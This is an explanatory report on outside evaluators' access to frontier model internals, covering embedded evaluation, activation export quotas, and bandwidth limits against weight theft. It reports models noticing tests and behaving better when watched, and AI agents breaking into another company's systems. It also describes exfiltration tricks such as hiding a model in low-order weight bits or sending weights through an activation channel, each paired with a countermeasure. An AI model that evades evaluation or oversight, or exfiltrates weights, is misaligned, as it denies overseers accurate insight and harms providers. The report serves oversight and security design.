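Frontier developers have mostly moved toward on-site work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. In September, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

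Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A month earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see.

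Access was much narrower in OpenAI's best-known case. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

None of these arrangements is publicly known to include exporting activations. Anthropic uses activations in its own safety assessments, so someone with access like an employee's might be able to read them on site.

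Under its arrangement with METR, Anthropic checks everything that leaves. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

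### When the trained product leaves instead

Server-side execution works well for probes because the finished probe is tiny. Dictionaries are different. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features has two large matrices, which on the 405B model come to

2 × 131,072 × 16,384 ≈ 4.3 billion weights

or 8.6 GB at two bytes each. One autoencoder for each of the 126 layers comes to 1.1 TB, which is more than the model itself.

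| Product | Weights | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or steering vector | 16,000 | 33 KB |
| Student with 4 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 GB |
| Autoencoder for one layer | 4.3 billion | 8.6 GB |
| Transcoder for one layer, same number of features | 4.3 billion | 8.6 GB |
| Student with 70 billion parameters | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB |
| Autoencoders for every layer | 541 billion | 1.1 TB |

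Training autoencoders on the server still greatly reduces how much data has to leave it. Autoencoders of this size typically train on about 8 billion tokens. The hidden states of every layer for that many tokens would come to 33 PB, which would take ten months to export at 10 gigabits per second. The finished autoencoders are 30,000 times smaller and can be exported in about 15 minutes. But a size limit that allows them would also allow a 70-billion-parameter student that a thief had trained on the same server, so the provider has to look at what a product computes.

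A chain of 126 autoencoders, without the model's layers in between, would at best return its input vector and would never predict the next token. A complete set of transcoders is more sensitive because it is a partial copy of the model. A student takes in text and predicts more text. The provider can often tell these three products apart by running them. It can learn more by reading the training code, which shows whether the product is trained to reconstruct a hidden state, as an autoencoder is, or to match the model's next-token probabilities, as a student is.

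A thief could try to hide a student model inside the autoencoders. The lowest two bits of each weight in the full set of autoencoders could hold 135 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter student stored at 8 bits per weight. In bfloat16, this would change each autoencoder weight by at most about 2%. The provider can prevent this by randomizing those bits before release, which harms an honest autoencoder no more than the hidden file would have.

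The most direct test would be to have an internal team train a student with and without the product and compare the results. Nobody appears to have published such a test for autoencoders or transcoders, so we don't know how much a released dictionary helps a thief.

A provider could also keep the dictionary beside the model and return only the features that are active on each token. If 100 features are active on a token, recording which ones and how strongly takes about 410 bytes per layer, roughly an eightieth of the size of the hidden state. But someone who also has the dictionary can turn that record back into an approximate hidden state. A provider that releases a dictionary should therefore treat feature records as hidden states.

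### A quota in tokens, layers and width

For whatever still leaves as raw activations, the provider can set a quota in numbers exported:

quota = tokens × layers × width

A quota of 100,000 tokens at full depth on the 405B model is

100,000 × 126 × 16,384 ≈ 206 billion numbers

which is 413 GB at 16 bits. It equals 12.6 million hidden states, and a team could spend them on a few tokens at every layer or many tokens at one layer. The table compares the quota with published research budgets, typical small projects of assumed size, and the lowest estimates for stealing one skill.

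| Project | Hidden states exported | Share of quota |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Linear probe, three layers | 60,000 | 0.5% |
| Patching, 1,000 pairs of prompts | 2.5 million | 20% |
| Activation oracle, only the hidden states it uses | 11 million | 87% |
| Small autoencoder study, one layer | 50 million | 4 times |
| Theft of one skill, one layer | 300 million | 24 times |
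| Autoencoder for general use, one layer | 4 billion | 317 times |
| Theft of one skill, every layer | 38 billion | 3,000 times |

The quota is about half the number of weights in the model, so it is too small, even in theory, to determine them all. Two teams that pooled their quotas would just reach the theoretical minimum, but any realistic theft would need far more.

The provider should count vectors before compression. If it counted only bytes, a thief could compress one layer's hidden states 64-fold and fit 806 million tokens into the same 413 GB. The provider should also count each average as one hidden state. A thief can recover one prompt's vector by subtracting the sum over the other 999 prompts from the sum over all 1,000, but a set of averages can't yield more vectors than there are averages in the set.

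Such a quota mainly hurts outside teams that train dictionaries, while the provider's own staff can carry on as before. Without exceptions or server-side training, outsiders would have to rely on dictionaries the provider chose to publish, and researchers who want to check those dictionaries would be no better off.

With server-side training, much of this becomes a matter of cost. Running 8 billion tokens through the 405B model and training one autoencoder per layer would take about 22,500 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Real projects would cost several times as much because they repeat the training with different settings. Public funding pays for NDIF's computers, but a closed provider would have to charge researchers or give them the computing time for free. Reviewing the jobs also takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack people with the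 right experience.

Some projects will still have a good reason to exceed the quota. Reviewers could first ask why the work can't run on the server, then have the team test its method on a single layer within the normal quota. If the results justify more data, the provider could release it in portions and check the latest results before releasing each one. At least one reviewer should come from outside the company, because the provider has an interest in blocking research that might embarrass it.

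### Why a raw feed conflicts with limits on weight theft

Some providers already restrict the data that leaves their systems to protect model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits, introduced with Claude Opus 4, on outgoing bandwidth from the computing environments that hold the weights. A thief who has broken into the system still has to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and a slow enough connection gives the company time to notice and block the transfer.

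Anthropic doesn't give the limits, but an assumed one of 1 MB per second shows how they work. At that speed:

- the finished probe leaves almost instantly
- the 413 GB quota takes 5 days
- the 405B model's weights take 9 days
- one layer's hidden states for 4 billion tokens take 4 years

A limit on outbound data that makes stealing the weights slow makes exporting activations for a dictionary practically impossible. One GPU running the 405B model and capturing hidden states at every layer produces about 2 GB of them per second, which matches the size of the weights every seven minutes. If a provider opened a connection fast enough to carry that data, the limit would no longer slow weight theft over that connection.

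The feed would also make it easier to hide theft of the model's weights. Anthropic relies on unusual bandwidth use as a sign of theft, and a large approved transfer makes heavy traffic normal. Weights and hidden states are both long files of numbers, so a hacker could send weights through the channel meant for hidden states. The provider could guard against this by rerunning the model on a random 1% of the tokens and comparing the results with the outgoing file. This adds only about 1% more computation, but the provider has to run the check before the file leaves.

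Anthropic says it may eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. That would rule out a live feed of activations and most remote server-side execution, but evaluators could still work on site.

The same report describes a control under which an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. A research team that wants to export more activations than its quota allows could go through a similar procedure.

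### The case for access and the case for security

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Bucknall and Trager, who proposed structured access in 2023, argued that the access a researcher needs depends on the research. The argument for internal access has since become stronger, because models increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them.

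Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the research institute AVERI, cites an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but tools that read its activations found signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who sees only text would miss most of these cases. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to receive activations by default wherever they have reason to suspect such awareness, along with versions of the model that the developer has steered to treat a test as real. Apollo Research evaluates models for frontier developers, so it would benefit from deeper access, but the measurements it cites are Anthropic's.

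To measure how much internal access helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each network on how well it separated lies from honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden states. Adding the hidden state closest to the output raised it to 0.98, and with that layer, only 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though scores for one of the models kept improving with deeper layers.

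These results favor access to activations, but they don't support exporting every layer, so a provider can reasonably ask which layers an audit needs. An auditor with internal access can also still miss a lie. The detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, even with all the layers Goyal and colleagues used. For one kind of lie, access to hidden states made the results worse.

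Security is a strong argument against raw export, because a provider can cancel an account or end a visit but can't take back a file. It is a much weaker argument against on-site work and limited server-side execution. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards such as temporary accounts, logs and access limited to what each evaluator needs. Apollo Research expects isolated environments to protect companies' secrets but leaves the technical details to later research.

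The two sides' goals are therefore largely compatible. A steered model returns ordinary text, and a lie detector can run beside the model and return a score. An auditor can use both without exporting any hidden states.

Who controls the environment remains in dispute. When researchers work on a provider's systems, the provider can see their tests, decide how long they have access and redact what they publish. It could also train the next model to pass the tests it has seen. It is also harder for outsiders to replicate the results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, which is more than even a raw feed of activations would give. An independent host could run the model for both sides and keep the researchers' code from the provider, but it would need a copy of the weights. Anthropic's 2025 rules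 require partners that host its models to have security equivalent to its own, a much stricter requirement than a service for open models has to meet.
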